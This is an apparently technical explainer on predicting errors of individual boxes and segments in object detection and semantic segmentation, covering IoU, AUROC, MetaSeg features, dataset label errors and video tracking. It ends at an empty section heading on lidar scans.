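# Predicting errors of individual detections and segments in object detection and semantic segmentation

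## Detector outputs, segmentation maps and their errors

Error prediction for object detection and semantic segmentation is the task of estimating whether a vision network has correctly marked each object in an image. An object detector draws rectangular boxes around objects such as cars and pedestrians and names each one. A semantic segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, which divides the image into areas such as road, building and person. Both make mistakes, and when they are used in a vehicle or a clinic, nobody is there to provide the correct answer. Developers can, however, train a small second model, the *error predictor*, to estimate whether each box or area is correct from the output of the first network, the *base network*. They train the error predictor beforehand on images that people have labeled by hand.

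### From pixels to segments

For each pixel, a segmentation network computes one probability per class, and these probabilities add up to one. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) presented street scenes from 50 cities, most of them German, with 19 classes for evaluation. Its images measure 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, so a network's full output for one image is about forty million numbers. One pixel might get 0.60 for person, 0.25 for rider, 0.10 for building and almost nothing for the other sixteen classes. The usual rule keeps the most probable class, here person. The finished map holds only that label, so a pixel at 0.60 looks the same as a pixel at 0.99.

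A semantic segmentation map labels each pixel with a class but does not identify individual objects. To approximate objects, researchers join neighbouring pixels of the same class into connected regions, or *segments*. *From Failure Prediction to Component Selection in Semantic Segmentation* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls these regions components and treats two pixels as neighbours if they touch at an edge or a corner. Segments do not always match objects. Two pedestrians who overlap in the image form one segment, and a pedestrian behind a lamp post may form two.

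### From candidate boxes to final boxes

A detector starts with far too many objects and deletes most of them. In the usual pipeline, which Schubert, Kahl and Rottmann (2020) describe in *MetaDetect*, the network computes a fixed number of *candidate boxes*. Each has four coordinates, a probability for every class, and a *score* between 0 and 1 that roughly indicates how likely the box is to contain an object. (Some newer detectors have no separate score and use the highest class probability instead.) YOLO26, a family of fast detectors that Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, can output 8,400 candidates per image, while an average Cityscapes image contains 7 people and 12 vehicles.

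A score threshold removes low-scoring candidate boxes. *Non-maximum suppression* (NMS) then removes duplicates. It moves the highest-scoring remaining box to the final list, deletes every other box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats until no boxes are left.

Both settings are choices that vary a good deal. Nakaya, Higuchi and Ishida (2026) kept boxes with scores as low as 0.001 from one detector and 0.05 from another in *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors*, a study of which images to label next. A lower score threshold misses fewer real objects but keeps more wrong boxes.

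Some current detectors do not need NMS. Jocher and colleagues note that most convolutional detectors still do, but that the transformer-based DETR family learns to output one box per object directly. YOLO26 by default returns at most 300 boxes without NMS. Users who want slightly higher accuracy can instead use its 8,400-candidate output with NMS.

### Overlap, and what counts as an error

Researchers compare a prediction with the truth using *intersection over union* (IoU), the area that the prediction and the true object share divided by the area that they cover together. If the true box around a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the predicted box has the same size but sits 10 pixels too far to the right, the two boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels. Together they cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.6. If the predicted box is off by 20 pixels, half its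 width, the shared area falls to 2,000 pixels, the covered area grows to 6,000, and the IoU drops to 0.33, below the commonly required 0.5.

*Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical matching rule for boxes. A detection can match only the pedestrian it overlaps most, and only if the IoU exceeds 0.5. A matched detection is a *true positive*, and an unmatched one is a *false positive*, as is a surplus detection of a pedestrian that another box fits better. A pedestrian without a match is a *missed object*, or false negative.

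The rule for segments is much more lenient. Rottmann, Hüger and colleagues (2019), in *Detection of False Positive and False Negative Samples in Semantic Segmentation*, count a predicted segment as a false positive only if it shares no pixel with an annotated region of the same class. They count an annotated segment as missed only if none of its pixels received the right class. A segment's IoU can still serve as a finer measure, with the union of all the annotated segments of its class that it touches treated as the true object. A variant, adjusted IoU, makes allowance for objects that the prediction splits into pieces.

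An invented street scene with five pedestrians and a poster shows how far the two rules can differ. The detector uses a score threshold of 0.3 and an NMS overlap threshold of 0.5.

| In the scene | Boxes (IoU above 0.5 needed) | Segments (any overlap suffices) |
|---|---|---|
| Woman crossing in front of the car | Box at IoU 0.82: true positive. Another box on her lower body at IoU 0.55: false positive | Segment at IoU 0.85: true positive |
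| Man at the kerb | Box on his upper body only, IoU 0.40: false positive, and the man counts as missed | Segment on his upper body only, IoU 0.40: true positive |
| Life-size figure on a poster | Box: false positive | Segment: false positive |
| Two friends, one partly in front of the other | One box: true positive. The other friend has no box: missed | One segment over both: true positive |
| Boy half behind a parked van | No box: missed | His pixels carry the label "car": missed |

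The image has two true positives, three false positives and three missed pedestrians under the box rule, and three true positives, one false positive and one miss under the segment rule.

The extra box on the woman survives because NMS compares boxes only with each other, not with the true outline. If one box covers the upper 82% of her figure and the other covers the lower 55%, at the same width, their IoU is only 0.37. NMS also removed a good box from one of the two friends. Each friend had a good candidate box, but the two boxes overlapped at 0.6, so NMS deleted the one with the lower score. The score threshold removed the boy's candidate box, which had a score of 0.2.

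The detector's one badly placed box for the man at the kerb counts as two errors. The segment rule has the opposite weakness. If the segmentation network had labelled only one of the friends, the overlap with their joint segment would still be above zero, so no miss would be counted. Kang and colleagues, who use the same zero-overlap rule, point out that it doesn't count a poorly drawn region as a failure if there is some overlap.

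Some schemes are finer, such as that of Nakaya and colleagues, which sorts every predicted box into one of six outcomes: correct, wrong class, wrong location, wrong class and location, duplicate, or background. The three false boxes in the scene would be a duplicate, a location error and a background detection. All such labels treat the annotation as correct, although annotators also overlook objects.

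### Judging objects one by one

The usual quality measures for these networks are averages over a whole dataset. For segmentation, the standard measure is the IoU of a whole class, counted in pixels over all test images. It divides the number of pixels that have the class in both the prediction and the annotation by the number that have it in at least one of the two. Cordts and colleagues warn that this measure favours objects that cover a large part of the image, and they added a second measure that gives small road users more weight. A pedestrian of 4,000 pixels takes up 0.2% of a Cityscapes image, so a network can miss that person entirely and still label 99.8% of the pixels correctly.

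A segmentation network with a high average score can also produce many wrong segments, and the average doesn't identify them. In *Prediction Error Meta Classification in Semantic Segmentation*, Rottmann, Colling and colleagues (2018) ran a network on the 500 Cityscapes validation images and obtained an IoU of 79.72%, averaged over the classes. Excluding segments too thin to have an interior, the network produced 45,194 segments, of which 11,331, or one in four, did not overlap any true region of their class.

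Detection benchmarks have the same gap, and it is sometimes worse. The most common test for pedestrian detectors on Cityscapes images counts only people who are at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible according to their annotated boxes. Feifel and colleagues show an image in which this filter excludes a pedestrian standing directly in front of the car.

An error predictor therefore works on single predictions and can perform two tasks. *Meta classification* means deciding whether each predicted box or segment is a true or a false positive. The output is usually a probability, and the user chooses the threshold. *Meta regression* means estimating the IoU of a box or segment without access to the annotation. In the street scene, a good meta classifier would give the figure on the poster a low probability of being a true positive, and a good meta regressor would estimate an IoU near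 0.40 for the box on the man at the kerb.

The idea came from image classifiers, which make one prediction per image. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested whether a threshold on the highest class probability separates correct predictions from wrong ones. This probability is misleading if read as the chance that a prediction is correct. On handwritten digits, wrong predictions had an average probability of 86%, and a digit classifier assigned 91% to random noise. But correct predictions tended to have even higher probabilities, so ranking predictions by probability still helped to identify errors.

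In 2018 Rottmann and colleagues extended this to segments. They also adopted the term "meta classification", which in older machine learning meant learning how much weight to give each member of a committee of classifiers. They used it to distinguish judging whether the network's classification is true from the classification itself. The 2019 review by Rottmann and colleagues named object detection as the logical next step, which Schubert and colleagues took in 2020. Boxes gave them less information to use than segments would have, because a box has a single distribution and a single score, while a segment has a probability distribution at each of its pixels. Schubert and colleagues also observed that the detector's own score threshold is already a crude meta classifier, which makes the score the natural baseline for an error predictor.

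### AUROC, R² and coverage

Accuracy is a poor measure of an error predictor. One of the image classifiers that Hendrycks and Gimpel tested was wrong on about 5% of its images, so an error predictor that labeled every answer correct would have been about 95% accurate without finding any errors. Three other measures are common. The ten invented boxes below, sorted by the IoU that a meta regressor predicted for them, illustrate all three.

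| Box | Predicted IoU | True IoU | True or false positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | true |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.85 | true |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.70 | true |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.00 | false |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.75 | true |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.80 | true |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.40 | false |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.60 | true |
| 9 | 0.20 | 0.10 | false |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | false |

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen true positive ranks above a randomly chosen false positive. Six true and four false positives make 24 pairs. False positive 4 ranks above true positives 5, 6 and 8, and false positive 7 ranks above true positive 8. The other 20 pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83. A random ranking gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. The calculation for a meta classifier is the same, but uses its probabilities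 instead of the predicted IoU. Hendrycks and Gimpel obtained 0.97 on handwritten digits and 0.87 on small photographs in a hundred classes.

The AUROC needs no threshold, but it depends on which boxes are in the pool. If someone lowers the detector's score threshold and ten more worthless boxes enter the table, all with a predicted IoU below 0.1, the AUROC rises to 80/84, or 0.95, although the order of the original ten boxes has not changed. AUROCs for different detector settings are therefore hard to compare.

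*R²* measures how much of the variation in true IoU a meta regressor explains. It compares the regressor with a baseline that predicts the average true IoU, here 0.50, for every box. The squared errors add up to 1.085 for the baseline and 0.63 for the regressor, so R² is 1 − 0.63/1.085, or 0.42. A perfect regressor has an R² of 1, and one no better than the baseline has an R² of 0. Box 4 accounts for 0.49 of the regressor's 0.63. If the regressor had predicted zero for that box, R² would have been 0.87.

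*Coverage* is the share of predictions that remain after the user rejects the least trusted ones. At full coverage, four of the ten boxes are false. Rejecting boxes 9 and 10 lowers coverage to 80% and leaves two false boxes among eight, or 25%. Box 4 remains even at 50% coverage because the predictor scores it too high. Kang and colleagues mainly use 90% coverage and apply it within each image, so that a ranking cannot look good merely because more segments are rejected in the hard images.

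The table has ten rows because the detector produced ten boxes, and a pedestrian it missed would have no row. An error predictor computes its rating from an output's position, size and probabilities, so it can rate a false positive but not a missed object, which has no output. For this reason, Nakaya and colleagues leave missed objects out of their error probabilities and count them separately. The failure measure of Kang and colleagues also excludes objects for which the network predicted no segment. In the street scene, an error predictor could rank all five boxes perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, and its output would still not show that the detector missed the boy behind the van.

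## Choosing the error label and the data to learn it from

An error predictor learns from a table in which each row stands for one box or segment that the base network produced. Most columns hold numbers computed from the network's output. The last column holds the *error label*, which is true or false positive for meta classification and the IoU for meta regression. A program derives these labels by comparing the predictions with annotated images, so they depend on the matching rule, the choice of images and how complete the annotations are.

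### What counts as correct

Under the segment rule, a predicted segment is a true positive if its IoU is above 0. A "person" segment of 2,000 pixels that lies almost entirely on a wall but overlaps a pedestrian's elbow therefore counts as a true positive. False positives are still common. Rottmann and colleagues found that 17,671 of 42,261 segments (42%) were false positives for a smaller network built for mobile devices, compared with 25% for their stronger network.

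Some poorly fitting boxes also reach the IoU of 0.5 that Schubert and colleagues require in MetaDetect to count a detection as correct. A box of the right size can be shifted sideways by a third of its width, and a box around the whole object can have twice the object's area. False positives with different consequences also get the same error label. In the street scene, the box on the upper body of the man at the kerb (IoU 0.40) is labelled the same as the box on the poster, although a car should brake for the man and not for the poster. The label for a duplicate depends on the matching rule. The second box on the woman, with an IoU of 0.55, is a true positive if the label is defined by IoU alone, but a false positive under one-to-one matching.

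*Automated Detection of Label Errors in Semantic Segmentation Datasets via Deep Learning* (Rottmann and Reese, 2022) uses a stricter rule for segments than one shared pixel. It counts a segment as a false positive if a quarter or less of the segment's pixels lie on annotated regions of its class. The segment on the wall is a false positive under this rule. A 50-pixel patch inside a 5,000-pixel bus still passes with a share of 1, because the share doesn't account for the part of the bus that the patch misses. For this reason, Rottmann and colleagues had advised against using this share as the only quality measure.

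The rule also determines what a meta classifier's output means. Under the segment rule, a probability of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the segment overlaps something of its class, while under the box rule it means a 90% chance that the box fits reasonably well. AUROCs for the two tasks are therefore not comparable.

### Adjusted IoU

Meta regression needs no threshold, but the ordinary IoU can understate how good a segment is. Suppose an annotated object has 1,000 pixels and the network predicts it as two segments of 600 and 300 pixels, both entirely inside the object. The network assigns the other 100 pixels, a strip between the two, to a different class. Compared with the whole object, the larger segment has an IoU of 600/1,000 = 0.60 and the smaller one an IoU of 0.30, although every pixel in both is correct. Rottmann and colleagues show a real example in which a predicted traffic light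 cuts a region of vegetation in two, and the small piece gets a very low IoU.

Their adjusted IoU removes this penalty. For a predicted segment *k* it is

|*k* ∩ *K′*| / |*k* ∪ (*K′* \ *Q*)|

where *K′* is the annotated area of the same class that *k* touches, and *Q* is the area of all predicted segments of that class that touch *K′*. In the example, *K′* has 1,000 pixels and *Q* covers 900 of them, which leaves 100. Together with the larger segment's own 600 pixels, the denominator is 700, and the adjusted IoU is 600/700 = 0.86. The smaller segment gets 300/400 = 0.75. Both still lose something for the 100 pixels that the network missed.

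*Q* includes only predicted segments of the same class as the object. The formal definition in the 2018 paper doesn't mention class, but later in the paper Rottmann and colleagues refer to "other predicted segments belonging to the same class". Without this restriction, *Q* would include the segment that covers the strip. Every pixel of a segmentation map belongs to some segment, so *Q* would always cover the whole object and the larger segment would get 600/600 = 1, no matter how much of the object the network had missed.

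The adjusted IoU is never lower than the ordinary one and is 0 in exactly the same cases, so the choice between them does not affect meta classification under the segment rule. In meta regression, however, R² rose with the adjusted version from 0.73 to 0.75 for the stronger network and from 0.80 to 0.81 for the smaller one.

Rottmann and Reese apply the same idea to annotated regions, to decide whether the network found each one. If two people of 1,000 pixels each stand slightly apart and one predicted segment of 2,100 pixels covers both, each person has an ordinary IoU of 1,000/2,100, or 0.48. Leaving the other person out of the union raises it to 1,000/1,100, or 0.91.

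### Images the base network has not seen

A base network usually makes fewer errors on its training images than on new ones, and its probabilities on the training images tend to lie closer to 0 and 1. An error predictor trained on the same images would have few errors to learn from, and what it learned about the probabilities would not hold on new images. Developers therefore need three separate sets of annotated images: one to train the base network, one to train the error predictor and one to test the error predictor. The second set can be small because each image supplies many training examples. Rottmann and colleagues, for example, got about 90 segments per image from the 500 Cityscapes validation images.

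Schubert and colleagues used KITTI, a collection of street images recorded from a car. They trained the detector YOLOv3 on the first 5,481 labelled images and kept the last 2,000 for MetaDetect. But for the detector Faster R-CNN, they used pretrained weights and evaluated on all the labelled images. They note that this detector might have overfitted the training data. Its scores were so close to 0 or 1 that they lowered the score threshold to as little as 10⁻¹² to get different sets of boxes.

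The paper's best results, an AUROC of 0.9993 and an R² of 0.92, come from this second set-up. Low score thresholds raise the AUROC by themselves, and at a threshold of 0.1 it was 0.97 for both detectors, so overfitting may not be the main reason the results are so high. Still, the Faster R-CNN results on KITTI are weak evidence of how well an error predictor would work on new images.

Developers should also assign whole images, not single rows, to the training and test sets. Boxes from one image show the same street in the same light, and often the same object. If a detector draws two false boxes on a poster, a random split of the rows may put one in each set. MetaDetect's inputs include the box coordinates, so an error predictor could classify the second box correctly just by recognising its position. Images taken moments apart cause the same problem. In their experiment with the driving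 simulator CARLA, Rottmann and Reese trained their networks on four simulated towns and kept a fifth for the rest of the experiment.

When no images can be set aside, Rottmann and Reese suggest cross-validation. The developer divides the dataset into, say, five parts and trains the base network once for each part, leaving that part out. Together, the predictions on the omitted parts cover the whole dataset, but the developer has to train the large network five times.

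The mix of true and false positives in the table matters too, because it changes the probabilities a meta classifier gives, though it hardly affects the ranking. Rottmann and colleagues left the mix as it was, while Schubert and colleagues balanced theirs with SMOTE, which generates artificial examples of the rarer label. If a meta classifier trained on balanced data gives a box a probability of 0.8, the odds that the box is a true positive are 4 to 1. Where only one box in ten is a true positive, the same evidence gives odds of 4 to 9, or a probability of 0.31.

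### Objects missing from the annotations

Even a careful split doesn't help if the annotations are wrong. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees et al., 2026) describes the re-annotation of images from four widely used datasets. Pascal VOC and COCO contain everyday photographs, and KITTI and Cityscapes contain street scenes. Three annotators in turn marked every possible object with a point, each adding objects that earlier annotators had missed. Two more drew or corrected a box around each point, and at least eleven voted on the object's class. Experts then removed duplicates. The project paid for 5,000 hours of annotation.

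Three experts searched 600 random images per dataset, or all 500 validation images for Cityscapes, and counted every visible object to find out what was still missing.

| Dataset | Objects missing from the original labels | Objects missing from the new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| COCO | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| KITTI | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| Cityscapes | 11.1% | 3.8% |

The KITTI figure includes objects in "don't care" regions, which the original annotators had deliberately left unlabelled. The COCO figure looks low because the new labels contain 40% more objects than the old ones, which suggests that more than a quarter were missing. COCO often marks a dense group of objects with a single region, and the two counts may treat such groups differently.

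Most of the missing objects are small. Penquitt and colleagues also did a separate count of only the objects that were at least 40 pixels tall and whose class was clear to the annotators. In that count, the missing boxes amount to 2.4% of the original number of boxes on both KITTI and Pascal VOC, 3.6% on Cityscapes and 7.3% on COCO. Wrong classes are rare in all four datasets. Badly placed boxes are more common, and they matter under the box rule because a good detection can fall below an IoU of 0.5 when the annotated box is misplaced.

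If annotators miss an object, a correct detection of it counts as a false positive, and a failure to detect it isn't counted. For example, suppose annotators label 800 of 1,000 pedestrians. A detector finds 720 of the labelled pedestrians and 100 of the unlabelled ones, and draws 100 boxes where there is no one. The evaluation counts 200 false positives, but half of them are real people. It also counts 80 missed pedestrians, or 10% of those labelled, although the detector missed 180, or 18% of them all. An error predictor trained on these labels is given 100 false positives that are really correct detections of small or half-hidden people. If it still rates such boxes as likely to be correct, a test with the same kind of missing labels counts that as a mistake.

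The KITTI results probably show both effects. When Penquitt and colleagues switched to the new labels, Grounding DINO's average precision, a standard accuracy score out of 100, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. This detector accepts class names as text and had no special training on KITTI. They attribute the gain to false positives that became true positives. RT-DETR, which was trained on the original KITTI labels, fell from 78.5 to 27.3. It had apparently learned to leave out what the annotators left out, and those omissions were not counted as misses under the old labels.

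Correcting the labels for an error predictor takes much less work than correcting them for a base network, because the error predictor needs fewer images. At the average working times that Penquitt and colleagues report, the points, boxes and eleven votes for the 500 Cityscapes validation images would take about 130 hours, not counting expert checks and extra votes on unclear objects.

### Error predictors as label checkers

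An error predictor can also help find missing annotations. If a predicted segment has an IoU of 0 but the meta classifier gives it a very high probability of being correct, the annotation may be wrong. Rottmann and Reese tested this by deleting 166 objects from the Cityscapes labels. A reviewer would have found 127 of them by checking all 2,244 predicted segments without a matching label, and 96 by checking only the 266 that the meta classifier rated highly.

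They then looked for real errors by reviewing the 200 highest-rated segments with an IoU of 0 in each of several datasets. Counting only clear cases, they confirmed annotation errors in 53% of these segments on the Cityscapes validation images, 47.5% on Pascal VOC and 67% on COCO-Stuff, a version of COCO with labels for every pixel. So about half of the meta classifier's most confident apparent mistakes were errors in the labels. The proportion is far lower when less confident predictions are included. Penquitt and colleagues found that only 0.4% to 2.1% of a detector's false positives, regardless of score, pointed to a label error.

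Schubert and colleagues noticed the same pattern with bounding boxes. Their MetaDetect paper shows KITTI detections with an IoU of 0 but a high meta classification probability. Each detection contains an unlabelled object of the predicted class.

A label for an object that does not exist is harder to find this way, because the base network may predict nothing there. *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (Schubert, Kahl and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by feeding the annotated boxes into the detector as extra candidates. It then computes the *loss* for every box, which measures how far the prediction disagrees with the label and is what a detector minimises in training. A high loss can indicate a missing label, a wrong class, a badly placed box or a label on empty background. Of the 200 suspected errors reviewed per dataset, up to 71.5% were real on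 public test sets, and 97% on a company's car-part images.

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, combined such checkers with human review. In their framework, Rechecked, a detector proposes boxes, a checker such as MetaDetect rates how likely each box is to reveal a label error, and paid annotators answer short questions about the box, such as whether it shows a real human. They tried it on the pedestrians in KITTI, which they also carefully relabeled. Even by strict criteria, at least 18% of the pedestrians had a missing or inaccurate label in the original dataset.

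The framework found hundreds of errors in less time than people would need just to draw the boxes. But of 330 label errors in one comparison, the boxes from one detector could reveal at most 186 and those from another at most 260. With looser criteria, up to 66% stayed hidden. If both the annotators and the detector overlook a pedestrian, there is no box to review. Correcting labels by asking eleven people only "Is the object a pedestrian?" introduced several hundred new errors, and low-quality labelling in general added more errors than it removed.

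MetaDetect improved on YOLOX's plain scores but did worse than Cascade R-CNN's. In the larger 2026 study, Penquitt and colleagues compared methods by F1 score, which combines the share of proposals that are real label errors with the share of label errors found. Ranking the false positives by Grounding DINO's score beat MetaDetect on all four datasets, by 44% to 31% on COCO and by 59% to 24% on KITTI. The flawed labels may be part of the reason. A meta classifier trained on the original annotations learns to give low scores to the kinds of objects that annotators tend to skip, which are the objects a label checker has to find.

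## Predicting which segments are false positives

Each row of the training table contains an error label and the numbers a model needs to estimate it. For segments, much of the later work starts from the numbers that Rottmann and colleagues introduced in 2018 with a method they later named MetaSeg. Using only the base network's class probabilities, MetaSeg computes how uncertain each pixel is, averages this over each segment, adds the segment's size and shape, and gives the result to a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier.

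### Uncertainty of a single pixel

MetaSeg uses two *dispersion measures*, numbers that state how spread out a pixel's class probabilities are. If there are *q* classes and *p*(*c*) is the probability of class *c*, the normalised entropy is

*E* = −Σ *p*(*c*) log *p*(*c*) / log *q*

where the sum runs over all classes. The probability difference is

*D* = 1 − *p*₁ + *p*₂

where *p*₁ is the largest probability and *p*₂ the second largest. Despite its name, *D* is high when the two are close together. Both measures are 0 if one class has a probability of 1, and both are 1 if all classes are equally probable.

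With three classes, a pixel with probabilities (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) has *D* = 1 − 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.90 and *E* = 0.943/1.099 = 0.86. A pixel with (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) has *D* = 0.15 and *E* = 0.36. By both measures, the first pixel is much more uncertain.

Entropy and *D* can also disagree, especially when there are many classes. With the 19 Cityscapes classes, a pixel with probability 0.5 for road and 0.5 for pavement has the highest possible *D*, 1, but an entropy of only 0.24. If a pixel has 0.8 for road and the other 0.2 spread evenly over the remaining 18 classes, about 0.01 each, its entropy is higher, 0.37, but its *D* is only 0.21. A pixel is misclassified when the correct class is not the most probable one, and *D* measures how close the second most probable class is to the first.

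This may be why the average *D* of a segment was the better indicator on Cityscapes. Its correlation with the adjusted IoU was −0.85, compared with −0.70 for average entropy. On brain scans with only four classes, average entropy did much better, with correlations of −0.88 and −0.84 for two networks.

### Interior, boundary and shape

Pixels at the edge of a segment usually have high dispersion, even if the segment is correct, because the class changes there. A plain average over the segment therefore depends heavily on its shape. Suppose *D* is 0.8 on the boundary and 0.1 inside. A segment of 20 by 50 pixels has 136 boundary pixels and 864 interior ones, so its average is 0.20. A segment of 4 by 250 pixels has the same area but 504 boundary pixels, so its average is 0.45. The thin segment appears more than twice as uncertain, although *D* is the same inside both.

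MetaSeg therefore averages each measure separately over the whole segment, its interior and its boundary. A pixel belongs to the interior if all eight of its neighbours are in the segment.

Another measure of shape is the number of pixels in a segment divided by the number on its boundary. This ratio is 7.4 for the compact segment above and 2.0 for the thin one. False segments often have ragged outlines, which lower the ratio. The table shows how the main features correlate with the adjusted IoU for the two base networks that Rottmann and colleagues tested, the strong Xception65 and the smaller MobilenetV2.

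| Feature of the segment | Xception65 | MobilenetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average *D*, whole segment | −0.85 | −0.85 |
| Average *D*, interior | −0.85 | −0.82 |
| Average *D*, boundary | −0.60 | −0.52 |
| Average entropy, whole segment | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| Average entropy, interior | −0.72 | −0.70 |
| Average entropy, boundary | −0.44 | −0.42 |
| Number of pixels | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Number of boundary pixels | 0.45 | 0.63 |
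| Pixels per boundary pixel | 0.51 | 0.71 |

The full list has 15 features, including the number of interior pixels, the number of interior pixels per boundary pixel, and four products of an average dispersion and a size ratio. Besides these 15, MetaSeg uses the segment's average probability for each class, because predictions of some classes are wrong more often than others.

### The logistic regression

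Before training, each feature is rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The logistic regression multiplies every feature *x* by a weight *w*, adds the products and a constant to get a total *t*, and converts it into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*))

Here *p* is the probability that the segment is a true positive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the constant is 1.5, the weight for average interior *D* is −1.5 and the weight for pixels per boundary pixel is 0.5. A segment with average values for both has a total of 1.5 and a probability of 0.82. For a segment whose average interior *D* is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean and whose pixels per boundary pixel are one standard deviation below it, the total is 1.5 − 2.25 − 0.5 = −1.25, and the probability falls to 0.22.

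Training chooses the weights that minimise

Σᵢ [−*y*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ − (1 − *y*ᵢ) log(1 − *p*ᵢ)] + λ Σⱼ |*w*ⱼ|

where *y*ᵢ is 1 if segment *i* is a true positive and 0 if it is a false positive. (The version printed in the 2018 paper has 1 − log *p* where log(1 − *p*) belongs.) For a true positive, a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.11 to the sum. For a false positive, the same probability adds 2.30, so confident mistakes are expensive.

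The last term is the *L1 penalty*, which sets the weights of features that contribute little to exactly zero. Several of MetaSeg's features overlap. For example, the two size ratios always differ by 1, because every pixel is either interior or boundary. A large λ removes almost all features, and lowering it step by step brings them back, roughly in order of usefulness.

### Results on street scenes and brain scans

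Rottmann and colleagues split the segments from the 500 Cityscapes validation images into random halves, trained on one half, tested on the other, and averaged the results of ten such splits.

| | Xception65 | MobilenetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Segments | 45,194 | 42,261 |
| False positives | 11,331 | 17,671 |
| AUROC, MetaSeg | 0.877 | 0.868 |
| AUROC, average entropy alone | 0.779 | 0.767 |
| Accuracy, MetaSeg | 81.9% | 78.9% |
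| Accuracy, average entropy alone | 76.3% | 68.6% |
| Accuracy, always answering "correct" | 74.9% | 58.2% |
| False positives caught | 6,851 | 14,976 |
| False positives not caught | 4,480 | 2,695 |

With Xception65, MetaSeg caught 60% of the false segments at the default threshold, which flags a segment if its probability of being a true positive is below 0.5. The accuracy implies that it also flagged about 3,700 correct segments, roughly a third of all the segments it flagged.

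For MobilenetV2, the share of false segments caught rises to 85%. False segments are more common for this network, so a doubtful segment more easily falls below the 0.5 threshold. The error predictor is no better at telling true from false segments here, and its AUROC is slightly lower. It also flags about 6,200 correct segments, a quarter of all correct ones. A user who wants to catch more of Xception65's false segments can raise the threshold and accept more false alarms.

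Most of the improvement over entropy came from a few features. As Rottmann and colleagues lowered the penalty weight λ, the first feature to enter was the average *D* of the interior, which alone beat average entropy. The next large gain came when the average *D* of the boundary and the class probabilities entered. The remaining features added little. Dropping the penalty altogether did not change the AUROC, and results were equally good on the training and test halves. With tens of thousands of segments and a few dozen weights, the model was unlikely to overfit.

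MetaSeg fails to flag a false segment if the segment's probabilities and shape resemble those of a correct one. This would probably happen with the life-size figure on a poster in the earlier street scene. If the network gives most of the figure's pixels a high probability for "person", the interior *D* is low and the outline is compact, and both features make MetaSeg rate the segment as more likely to be correct.

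The method also worked on magnetic resonance images of brain tumours, where about 98% of the pixels are background. For a network that segments the scans slice by slice, the AUROC was 0.919, compared with 0.867 for entropy alone. A network that uses several neighbouring slices gave almost the same values. For the first network, the method's accuracy was 89.4%, only slightly above the 88.3% achieved by always answering "correct", because only 12% of the segments were false.

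### Following segments through a video

MetaSeg processes each image separately, but cars record video, and false segments may flicker from one frame to the next. *Time-Dynamic Estimates of the Reliability of Deep Semantic Segmentation Networks* (Maag, Rottmann and Gottschalk, 2019) therefore gives the error predictor a segment's features from the current frame and up to ten earlier ones.

To do this, they first had to recognise the same segment in successive frames. Their tracking method works on the finished segmentation maps and needs no additional network:

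1. It treats segments of the same class that lie within 10 pixels of each other as one.
2. It shifts each segment from the previous frame by the distance its centre moved in the frame before, and matches it to a segment of the same class that it now overlaps sufficiently. If there is none, it looks for one whose centre is close to the expected position.
3. It tries the remaining segments again without the shift.
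4. For segments that disappeared for a few frames, it fits a straight line through their earlier positions and looks for a match near the predicted one.
5. It gives every segment that is still unmatched a new identity.

Maag and colleagues also tried more flexible error predictors: a small neural network and *gradient boosting*, which adds up many small decision trees, each trained to reduce the error left by the earlier ones. They used videos from VIPER, a dataset recorded in a computer game, and real videos from KITTI. The table gives the best AUROC for each model and the number of frames used to get it. They trained the KITTI models on human labels.

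| | VIPER | KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| Average entropy alone, one frame | 0.740 | 0.758 |
| Logistic regression | 0.834 (7 frames) | 0.851 (1 frame) |
| Neural network | 0.845 (11 frames) | 0.874 (10 frames) |
| Gradient boosting | 0.860 (4 frames) | 0.887 (6 frames) |

Maag and colleagues report gains of up to 0.050 over a linear model on a single frame, but the largest gain comes from using both more frames and a stronger model. The stronger model probably accounts for much of the improvement, because on KITTI, logistic regression did best with a single frame, and gradient boosting benefited less from additional frames than the neural network did.

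Two things probably limited how much the history helped. In VIPER, the average segment lasted only 4.4 frames, although segments with at least 1,000 interior pixels lasted about 20. Small segments, which include many of the doubtful ones, therefore had little history to use. In KITTI, only 142 of the 12,223 images had labels, giving 4,877 labelled segments. Adding ten frames multiplies the number of features by eleven, and the models overfitted with so few examples.

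The VIPER figures may also be somewhat too high, because Maag and colleagues drew 38,000 segments from 13 videos and split them at random, without keeping neighbouring frames together.

Because KITTI has few labelled images, Maag and colleagues ran the stronger Xception65 on the unlabelled ones and used its output as labels to train an error predictor for MobilenetV2. Gradient boosting trained only on these labels reached an AUROC of 0.864 when tested on human labels, compared with 0.887 when trained on human labels. A developer with a strong but slow network can thus train a nearly as accurate error predictor for a fast one without annotating any training images, but still needs some labelled images to test it.

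Running the base network several times on the same image can also give more information. In their 2019 review, Rottmann and colleagues describe a version of MetaSeg that cuts out nested crops with a common centre, enlarges them to the same size and runs the network on each. It then uses the average and variance of the dispersion measures across the crops. Results improved by about 3 percentage points, roughly half of which came from replacing the linear models with neural networks.

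### Segments in lidar scans

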